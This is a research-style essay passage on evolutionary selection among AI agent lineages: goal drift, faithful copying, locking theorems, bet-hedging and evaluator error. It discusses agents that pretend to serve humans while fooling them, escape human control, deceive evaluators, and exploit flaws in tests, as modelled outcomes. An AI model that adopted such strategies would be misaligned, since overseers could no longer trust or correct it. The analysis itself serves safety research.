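Some goals rule out winning strategies. A sales agent that will not lie cannot copy a rival that wins by lying. If honesty reduces its growth by 5%, the honest agent falls behind by a factor of 1.6 over 100 periods, unless customers reward its honesty. Agents without strict rules can face a similar problem. As Carlsmith points out, the most competitive strategy might cause suffering or require tyranny. An agent that wants to prevent suffering could adopt a strategy that causes it, but would then be working against its own goal.

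Shulman's civilization could put off creating happy lives, but some goals cannot be postponed. An agent that wants to keep today's patients alive, for example, has to spend resources on them now. Carlsmith describes the need to protect frail humans as a possible weakness, since a rival with no one to protect can put all its resources into growth or threaten the people the agent cares about.

Christiano thinks that people who care less about the distant future will end up with less influence over it, but he regards this as a one-time loss, after which agents that do care can keep imitating one another's strategies. Wei Dai replied in a comment on Christiano's post that even a one-time loss could be enormous if more thought would have led people to give the future much more weight.

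Partners may also care about an agent's goals, not just its behavior. An agent that serves its customers only while it needs them behaves like a loyal one during that time. A customer who could see its goals would choose the loyal agent, perhaps even if it was a little slower. In that case the strategy-adoption argument fails, and competition favors good goals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites earlier work in which concern for others could survive selection if others could observe and reciprocate it. But nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably, so this advantage is hard to obtain.

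The assumption that agents plan well is also open to doubt. Wei Dai argued that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that defers to their mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that people don't need to choose the strategy themselves. They could ask an AI to gain resources and leave them in control, and the AI could use everything its rivals know about which resources are worth having. That answer works only if the AI is as capable as its rivals and does leave people in control.

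Carlsmith adds that agents that reflect less may have an advantage, even when they make mistakes by their own standards, because they do not stop to ask whether a strategy is acceptable. One commenter on the talk suggested that people use "values" to mean either the habits by which an animal or a culture survives or goals that have nothing to do with survival. The strategy-adoption argument applies to goals of the second kind, held by an agent that chooses its habits to suit them. It does not apply to agents that cannot plan, like those in the simulated arithmetic market, where selection acted directly on the prompts.

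The premise that almost any agent can use more resources has exceptions. An agent that wants to finish one job and stop has no reason to make a thousand copies of itself. Agents at the other extreme, which Carlsmith calls locusts, want expansion for its own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else could not do the same without destroying what it was competing for.

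Locusts are also harder to bargain with. Two agents with ordinary goals may waste most of their resources on an arms race, but both would prefer to avoid it, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. A locust has no such reason if it values weapons and growth for their own sake. Carlsmith expects some pressure toward such values even among ordinary agents, because an agent that begins to value means such as money or power as ends may gain a competitive advantage.

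Carlsmith concedes that the locust is a somewhat unfair example. Some possible goal is bound to do better in competition than any given set of good values, but an agent with that goal may never arise. The chance that one does depends partly on how many different goals appear across lineages, so variation in goals could matter.

### When serving humans pays

The theorem in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* gives conditions under which competition favors serving humans, even when this reduces replication. Lo and Zhao call this behavior alignment. An aligned agent gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to make new copies, while a self-directed agent keeps them all. Each lineage has an inherited share *f* of aligned agents.

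In each generation, with probability *p*, a shock such as a fault in the lineage's shared weights hits every agent in the lineage at once. Humans can help agents recover from a shock and reward them in normal times. They help an aligned agent with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between these probabilities, *r* = 2*s* − 1, measures how well humans direct their help.

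*B* is the normal-time reward as a fraction of what a self-directed agent produces. After a shock, each agent can leave *h*ₐ new copies through its lineage's own efforts and a further *h*ₕ if humans help. As long as *h*ₕ is above zero, the share *f* that grows fastest in the long run is as follows:

- If humans help both kinds of agent equally (*s* = 1/2), the best share is zero.
- If humans favor aligned agents and *rB* ≥ *c*, the best share is 100%.
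- If humans favor aligned agents but *rB* < *c*, the best share is

*f* = *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*,

or the nearest value between zero and 100% if the formula gives something outside that range.

When humans help everyone equally, aligned agents bear the burden of a service that benefits their competitors just as much. When *rB* is at least *c*, the extra reward at least offsets the loss from serving. In the remaining case, serving works as insurance, because a lineage that serves grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better after a shock. The first term in the formula is the value of that insurance. The second subtracts the help that self-directed agents get by mistake, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

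Suppose that shocks come once in 50 generations, serving uses up 10% of an agent's resources, and humans give no rewards in normal times. The best share of aligned agents is then as follows:

| How often humans help the right kind of agent | The lineage's own recovery, relative to human help | Best share of aligned agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 90% | None | 8% |
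| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |

In the first row, a lineage in which no agent serves grows fastest until the first shock, then dies out because no agent restores it. If every agent serves, the lineage survives the shocks but loses 10% of its growth factor in every normal generation. With 20% serving, it loses only 2%, and some agents recover from each shock.

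The calculation assumes that agents in a lineage act independently, so that some serve while others do not. It also treats the accuracy of human help as fixed, although people may lose interest in directing it well. Checking how agents behave takes effort from the people who do it, while everyone benefits. If the number of agents grows faster than humans' capacity to restore them, each agent gets less help. If lineages can recover on their own, serving is less worthwhile.

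Punishment can also favor the wrong behavior. Lo and Zhao give an example in which humans misjudge 10% of agents and punish those they judge self-directed by preventing a fraction of their copies. Serving reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 10%, pretending to serve by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Real service does best only if the fraction prevented is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, agents make more copies by being self-directed and accepting the penalty. Above it, pretending does best, because humans sometimes punish agents that really serve but are always fooled by pretenders.

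Lo and Zhao define alignment by behavior, so their theorem doesn't establish the agents' final goals. An agent that planned well could assign a fifth of its copies to serving humans as insurance, whatever those goals were. It could also change that share much faster than selection would. In the first row of the table, a lineage with 20% of its agents serving humans grows about 0.4% faster per generation than one with 10%. If the faster-growing lineage starts at a thousandth the size of the other, it takes about 1,800 generations on average to catch up, or more than 400 years at one generation every three months. An agent that understood the situation could change its own share from 10% to 20% at once.

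### Favored goals and changing goals

Competition may favor certain goals without favoring lineages whose goals change, though both kinds of selection would shift the goals in a population. If selfish agents outcompete helpful ones, as Hendrycks expects, the average agent becomes more selfish over time. This can happen even if every lineage copies its goals perfectly, because the selfish lineages grow faster than the helpful ones.

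*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models a population in which each lineage keeps the same share of aligned agents throughout, and the population changes only because some lineages outgrow others. If humans control replication at first and later stop, the population moves toward the best share, whatever mix the humans left behind, as long as some lineage has that share. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, providing service reduces an agent's growth by 5% per generation, and humans no longer favor the agents that provide it. Over 50 generations without shocks, the ratio of fully aligned agents to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value, even though no lineage changes.

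Once a lineage has the favored goals, changing them usually slows its growth. Suppose that agents with these goals grow by 10% per period and agents with any other goals grow by 8%. One lineage copies the favored goals exactly. In another, 1% of the agents with the favored goals switch to other goals in each period. If both lineages start at the same size and all their agents have the favored goals, the faithful lineage is about 1.6 times as large after 100 periods. By then, only 59% of the variable lineage's agents still have the favored goals.

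A variable lineage can gain if no lineage has the favored goals yet. Lo and Zhao note that selection cannot produce the best type if it is missing. A lineage that keeps trying new goals may be the first to find ones that help it grow, and its habit of changing goals can then spread along with those goals by hitchhiking. But the new goals have to change what its agents do. If planners with other goals can already use the same strategy, the new goals give the lineage no lead.

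A lineage can therefore win because its goals changed and then do better by preventing further changes. An agent that came to value expansion for its own sake would have good reason to make sure its copies did too. If its lineage then took over, faithful copying would spread that goal, and lineages that had preserved better goals could still disappear.

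## When faithful copies win and when variation still pays

A lineage that stops changing keeps its goals but gives up any improvements it has not yet found. Premise 7 of the mutator argument is that new variants continue to bring advantages, so lineages that keep changing eventually overtake those that stop. The reduction principle gives a reason to doubt this, because selection favors less variation near an equilibrium. But AI systems that design their own successors may never approach an equilibrium.

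### Descent on a one-way tree

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of AI programs, each of which designs particular new programs with fixed probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power humans decide to give its descendants, so this is a breeder scenario. Descent goes only one way, because a terabyte of memory can hold about 10^(2.4 trillion) different programs and a lineage will almost certainly never arrive at the same one twice. DNA mutations, by contrast, can reverse, which lets a biological population settle into a stable mixture of types.

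Let *y*ₙ(*t*) be the number of copies of program *n* in generation *t*, *f*ₙ its fitness, and *Q*ₘₙ the probability that a successor designed by *n* is program *m*. Then

*y*ₘ(*t* + 1) = Σₙ *Q*ₘₙ *f*ₙ *y*ₙ(*t*).

Nothing in this equation makes fitness rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness can fall toward zero. A program with low fitness may also have excellent descendants, as some ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did. Harris therefore measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. If one copy of program *n* has *Z*ₙ(*s*) descendants after *s* generations, its exponent is the limit of

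*Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*)

as *s* grows, which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. This is a geometric mean, so bad generations weigh heavily. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 3 and 1 triples every two generations, and its exponent is √3, or about 1.73. It eventually loses to a lineage with a steady fitness of 1.8, even though its own fitness averages 2.

No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the best its descendants will do. In one of Harris's examples, a founder with a fitness of 1 has two kinds of offspring, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Every later program also has one fitter and one less fit kind of offspring, but the size of the step halves each generation. A lineage that always steps up approaches a fitness of 2. One that steps up to 1.5 and then down to 1.25 can never exceed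 1.5, so its share of the population shrinks to nothing, although all its members may be fitter than the founder.

### When locked copies take over

Harris then adds a condition called locking. Each time a program designs a successor, the result has at least a fixed chance, *η*, of being a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever clones itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has a ceiling, average fitness approaches it and locked copies take over the population.

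Suppose the ceiling is 2 and the locking chance is 0.1. An unlocked program leaves at most two successors on average, and at least a tenth of them are locked. The unlocked population can therefore multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation. Locked copies never unlock, so nothing replenishes it. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 has appeared, its locked copies multiply by 1.95, and over 50 generations they gain on the unlocked population by a factor of at least

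(1.95/1.8)^50 ≈ 55.

If there was one of them for every 1,000 unlocked programs at the start, they are in the majority after about 86 generations.

With a locking chance of 0.01, the limit for the unlocked population is 1.98, and copies locked at 1.95 might lose to it. The theorem still holds, because programs closer to the ceiling eventually appear and some of their copies lock too.

The result depends partly on the assumption that locking is permanent, but an owner can unlock a real agent by letting it change again. Suppose owners unlock 1% of locked copies each generation. In the example, unlocked programs then settle at about 9% of the population if all of them are at the ceiling, and at less otherwise. So most programs are still locked, but variation doesn't disappear.

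Faithful copying also lets a lineage use designs that small changes would ruin. Harris reviews a biological result known as survival of the flattest, in which fitness depends on *d* traits and falls off around a peak in the shape of a bell curve. A population that keeps mutating around the peak multiplies each generation by

*f*ₘₐₓ × [2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))]^(*d*/2),

where *f*ₘₐₓ is the height of the peak and *ν* is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the width of the peak. Take two traits and a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation. The population multiplies by 0.76 and dies out. On a peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide, it multiplies by 1.36. A lineage that copies itself exactly could stay on the taller peak and double every generation. Software often resembles the narrow peak, since changing one line can stop a program from working.

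However, the locking theorem is about fitness, which need not match what people want. In another version of the model, fitness is the sum of an agent's real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and the two evolve independently. A program can reach the fitness ceiling only if both are at their maximum, so selection maximizes both, and locked copies then preserve the deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automatic tests instead of human judgment. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though agents could still exploit flaws in the tests.

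### Locked copies with unlocked ancestors

Nearly every agent can be a locked copy even though the population descends from the few programs that kept changing. Harris shows this with a single line of programs whose fitnesses are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. A share *η* of each program's offspring are locked copies, and the rest become the next program in the line. Locked copies as a whole take over the population, but each set of them eventually loses to copies locked later at a higher fitness, as those locked at 3/4 do to those locked at 9/10.

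If the locking chance is 0.1, the most common agents in generation 100 are copies of the 26th program in the line, and only about one agent in 1,600 is still changing. By generation 200, the most common agents are copies of the 39th program, and about one in 7 million is still changing.

So the winners copy faithfully, but they don't necessarily have the founder's goals. A program's copies keep whatever goals it had when it locked. Suppose each step along the changing line has a 1% chance of altering the goals. The 26th program then has a 78% chance of still having the original ones, and the 39th has a 68% chance.

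The model treats the population as infinitely divisible, so even a tiny fraction of an agent can keep leaving descendants. In a real population of a million agents, the changing line would probably have died out by generation 200, and the best locked copies at that point would remain dominant. A developer can prevent this by funding a few experimental agents, however small their market share. Most agents can then be exact copies while a small research line continues to change.

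### What happens without a ceiling

If fitness can rise forever, locked copies need not take over. In Harris's example of this case, each program in the line is much fitter than the last. A tenth of its offspring are locked copies, some become the next program, and the rest fail and leave no offspring. The outcome depends on how large each improvement is and how many changes fail. With a locking chance of 0.1, the long-run shares are as follows:

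| Fitness of each new program relative to the last | Offspring that fail | Locked copies | Still changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | None | 37% | 63% |
| 1.1 times | 80% | Practically all | Practically none |
| 2 times | 80% | 84% | 2% |
| 100 times | 80% | 11% | 10% |

The remaining agents in the last two rows are failures. Steady improvements of 10% keep most of the population changing if every change works, but not if most changes fail. When each new program is 100 times as fit as the last, its offspring far outnumber all the copies locked before it, and most of those offspring are failures. Average fitness still rises without limit in this example because the few successes are so fit.

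A shortage of computers would not create the kind of ceiling the theorem requires, because shares of the population depend only on the programs' relative fitness. If the total number of agents can't grow, each improvement reduces the number of agents with older designs instead of enlarging the population, and the shares in the table stay the same. The outcome depends on whether new designs can keep beating old ones by a similar factor.

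AI agents probably cannot keep improving forever. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organization, treats the feedback loops in which AI builds better AI as having physical limits. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes technological maturity, a hypothetical point at which people or machines have invented every major technology and new inventions no longer upset the balance of power. But an ultimate limit may not constrain the next thousand generations, and until improvement slows, a population can behave as if there were no limit.

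Even endless improvement would not by itself favor variable lineages. Unlike a faithful lineage, Harris's locked copies can't adopt a change even after testing it. They also can't borrow code from other programs, because the model leaves out merging, reuse and all communication between AIs. A developer who tests changes on trial copies can benefit from each new improvement without releasing the failures. So premise 7 can be true and faithful lineages can still win, as long as they keep adopting improvements. But each change they adopt is another chance for their goals to shift unnoticed, as with repeated retraining.

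### Shocks that nobody foresaw

Exact copies share every weakness, so an event that disables one may disable them all. One form of protection against such events is known in biology as bet-hedging, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as a strategy that lowers a lineage's average fitness but raises its geometric mean fitness. Some bet-hedgers produce several kinds of offspring, so that no single event hits them all equally, while others produce offspring that all avoid risk.

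*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* revisits an example in which a population divides its offspring between two habitats. The part in the risky habitat multiplies by 1.2 in two generations out of three and by 0.7 in the third. The part in the safe habitat always multiplies by 0.98, so a population that lived only there would slowly die out.

| Offspring in the risky habitat | Average growth per generation | Long-run growth per generation |
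|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% | 0.27% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 0.34% |
| 0% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

Sending a fifth of the offspring to a habitat where they decline makes the population grow faster in the long run, because it loses less in the bad generations. The benefit here is small, since after 1,000 generations the population that hedges is typically only about twice as large as the one that doesn't. According to the paper's title, the strategy with the highest geometric mean is not always the one most likely to survive.

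Bet-hedging is compatible with faithful copying. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* describes diversified bet-hedging as the strategy of a single genotype that produces different individuals. Max Planck Society's *Bacteria expect the unexpected* (2009) reports an experiment in which a strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved this ability under rapidly changing conditions and could then produce varied offspring without further mutations. The lineages in Lo and Zhao's model can also copy faithfully. They do best by dividing their members between two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds, and every generation can inherit the same division.

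Weinreich and colleagues call this within-generation noise and distinguish it from the between-generation noise that mutation produces. They expect an intermediate amount of each to be best. Selection on within-generation noise is probably weaker, because a lucky individual passes less of its luck to its offspring. But that helps a lineage stay faithful, because unlucky results also disappear.

An AI company can hedge in the same way by planning a mix of designs and copying each one exactly. It might run 80% of its agents on its best design and 20% on a slower one from a different supplier, and give both the same goals. If a faulty update disables the first design, the company can rebuild from the second.

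A plan covers only the dangers that the planner can imagine. Two designs may look different and still fail together because they rely on the same base model or cloud provider. Random changes might remove a flaw that nobody knew about, but most would leave it in place or break something else. Designs that teams developed independently offer better protection, and they don't require any agent to miscopy itself.

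Varied goals help a lineage survive mainly when a shock targets particular goals. Suppose a government identifies and shuts down every agent that pursues a certain goal. If 1% of a lineage's agents have drifted to other goals, they survive, and if they grow by 10% per generation, the lineage regains its old size in about 48 generations. Selection would favor this lineage over one whose agents all kept the original goal and were shut down. But none of the surviving agents would pursue the original goal, so an agent that cared about that goal would have no reason to let its copies drift.

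### Rivals that exploit predictability

A competitor can study an agent and prepare for what it will do. The closest biological parallel is an arms race with parasites. In *Coevolution with viruses drives the evolution of bacterial mutation rates*, Pál, Maciá and colleagues (2007) grew the bacterium *P. fluorescens* with and without a virus that infects it. Within 200 generations, a quarter of the populations living with the virus had evolved mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher, because of mutations in genes for mismatch repair. None of the populations without the virus showed a significant change. The populations with the higher mutation rates were also more likely to drive their viruses extinct.

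This is strong evidence that premise 7 can hold when rivals keep adapting, because each new defense loses its value once the virus evolves a way around it. Still, three quarters of the populations living with the virus did not become mutators during the experiment. High mutation rates also produce more social cheats, bacteria that exploit others of their own kind (O'Brien, Rodrigues and Buckling, 2013). An AI lineage that let its agents' goals vary could have a similar problem if some agents stopped cooperating with the rest.

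Some bacteria vary only the parts that their enemies can exploit. *Adaptive evolution of highly mutable loci in pathogenic bacteria* describes "contingency" genes that mutate often and "housekeeping" genes that mutate rarely, and argues that this arrangement is itself an adaptation. It lets the bacteria try out responses to unpredictable features of their host while limiting the damage to everything else.

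Even these genes can change too often. *How does feedback from phage infections influence the evolution of phase variation* models *Campylobacter jejuni*, a bacterium that can switch between a form that resists a virus and one that doesn't. Very fast switching keeps producing vulnerable cells, in which the virus multiplies. If the resistant form also grows more slowly, the switching rate evolves to an intermediate value. The model matched the rate seen in real bacteria, about one switch per 1,000 cells per generation, only when the virus was present and the growth disadvantage fell within a narrow range.

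AI agents can be unpredictable without changing their code. Imagine an agent that guards two servers but can check only one at a time. A successful attack does 3 units of damage on the first server and 1 unit on the second. If the agent checks the first server with probability *q*, an attacker who knows *q* can expect to do 3(1 − *q*) units of damage there, or *q* units at the second. The agent does best when these are equal, at *q* = 3/4, which limits the expected damage to 0.75 units. Always checking the first server would allow 1 unit, and choosing by a coin toss would allow 1.5. Every copy can follow the same rule with its own random numbers, and an attacker gains nothing by reading the code.

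Making random choices isn't enough to protect an agent if an attacker has found a flaw in the agent itself, such as a message that makes it hand over its passwords. If the flaw comes from the model's weights, the same message may work on every copy. If the agents were split equally among five independently built designs, the message might work on only a fifth of them. This is a good reason to vary designs, and perhaps to replace them often, but the designs can still share the same goals.

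A rival can also exploit an agent's goals. If it knows that an agent will do anything to protect its patients, it can threaten the patients. Copies with varied goals would be harder to threaten, because the rival couldn't tell which threat would work on which copy. But an agent could get much of the same protection by keeping its goals secret or by reliably refusing to give in to threats. Customers and partners, though, have less reason to trust an agent whose goals they can't see.

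### Errors that every search shares

Directed search improves whatever its evaluator measures. If the evaluator is wrong, searching harder does not help, and lineages that use the same evaluator make the same mistake. Lo and Zhao prove a theorem about this case, using a model in which the best share of agents to put on the first of two actions equals the probability *p* that this action pays off. If the evaluator's target is a different share, *p̃*, agents search and learn their way toward *p̃*, but the number of offspring they leave still depends on *p*.

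By the evaluator's measure, they improve exactly as fast as they would with a correct target, and faster when they try more variants. But their true growth regret never reaches zero. It levels off at *R*, the regret of choosing *p̃* when *p* is best.

Suppose the best share is 0.60, the agents start at 0.40, and the evaluator aims at 0.55. The agents' regret quickly falls by 94%, from 0.081 to 0.0051, and then stops falling. The mistake in the target is easy to miss because the agents do make most of the possible improvement.

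The population can recover if it contains a lineage that already has the right behavior. That lineage grows faster than the others by *R*, about 0.5% per generation. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, it needs about ln(9,999)/0.0051, roughly 1,800, generations to reach half the population. Chance typically shifts this by some 800 generations in either direction. 1,800 generations take five years at one a day and 900 years at one every six months.

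| Share the evaluator aims at, when 0.60 is best | Growth advantage of the correct lineage | Generations to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 460 |
| 0.55 | 0.5% | 1,800 |
| 0.59 | 0.02% | 44,000 |

Small errors do less harm but last much longer. Selection can correct them only because agents multiply according to their real results. If people instead use the faulty evaluator to choose which agents to copy, the correct lineage never gains an advantage.

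The lineage that corrects the error never changes its behavior, so this theorem doesn't support variable lineages. If its copies had routinely varied, many of them would have moved away from 0.60. The population needs differences between lineages, but each lineage can copy itself faithfully.

Variation within a lineage would matter if no lineage had the right behavior yet. A mutator lineage whose agents aim for 0.55 might produce a few that choose 0.60 by chance. Those few would gain about 0.5% per generation, but a mutational load of 1%, like that of the mutators in the LTEE, would more than cancel the gain. Blind variation is therefore a better remedy for large errors than for small ones. In this example, the gain from fixing the evaluator's error matches the load only when the error reaches about 7 percentage points.

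People can also look for the error directly. A developer who recorded which action succeeded in each generation could distinguish a probability of 0.60 from one of 0.55 with reasonable confidence after about 400 generations. Selection would take more than four times as long to make the correct lineage common. A developer who can collect many independent observations within one generation could detect the difference sooner. Developers could instead give different groups of agents different evaluators and compare their results in use. This works best if separate teams build the evaluators from different data, since evaluators with a common source may make the same mistake.

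If people agree on what counts as a good result, none of these remedies requires agents with different goals. But if the shared error is in the goals themselves, better records won't reveal it, because they measure success by the same mistaken standard. Keeping several lineages with different goals would then preserve alternatives that people might later prefer. Each lineage could copy its own goals exactly, but people would need to protect the less competitive ones, since selection wouldn't preserve them. People would also have to remain willing to switch. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who uses advanced technology to make their own faith unshakeable, and who could then never choose an alternative even if every one were available.
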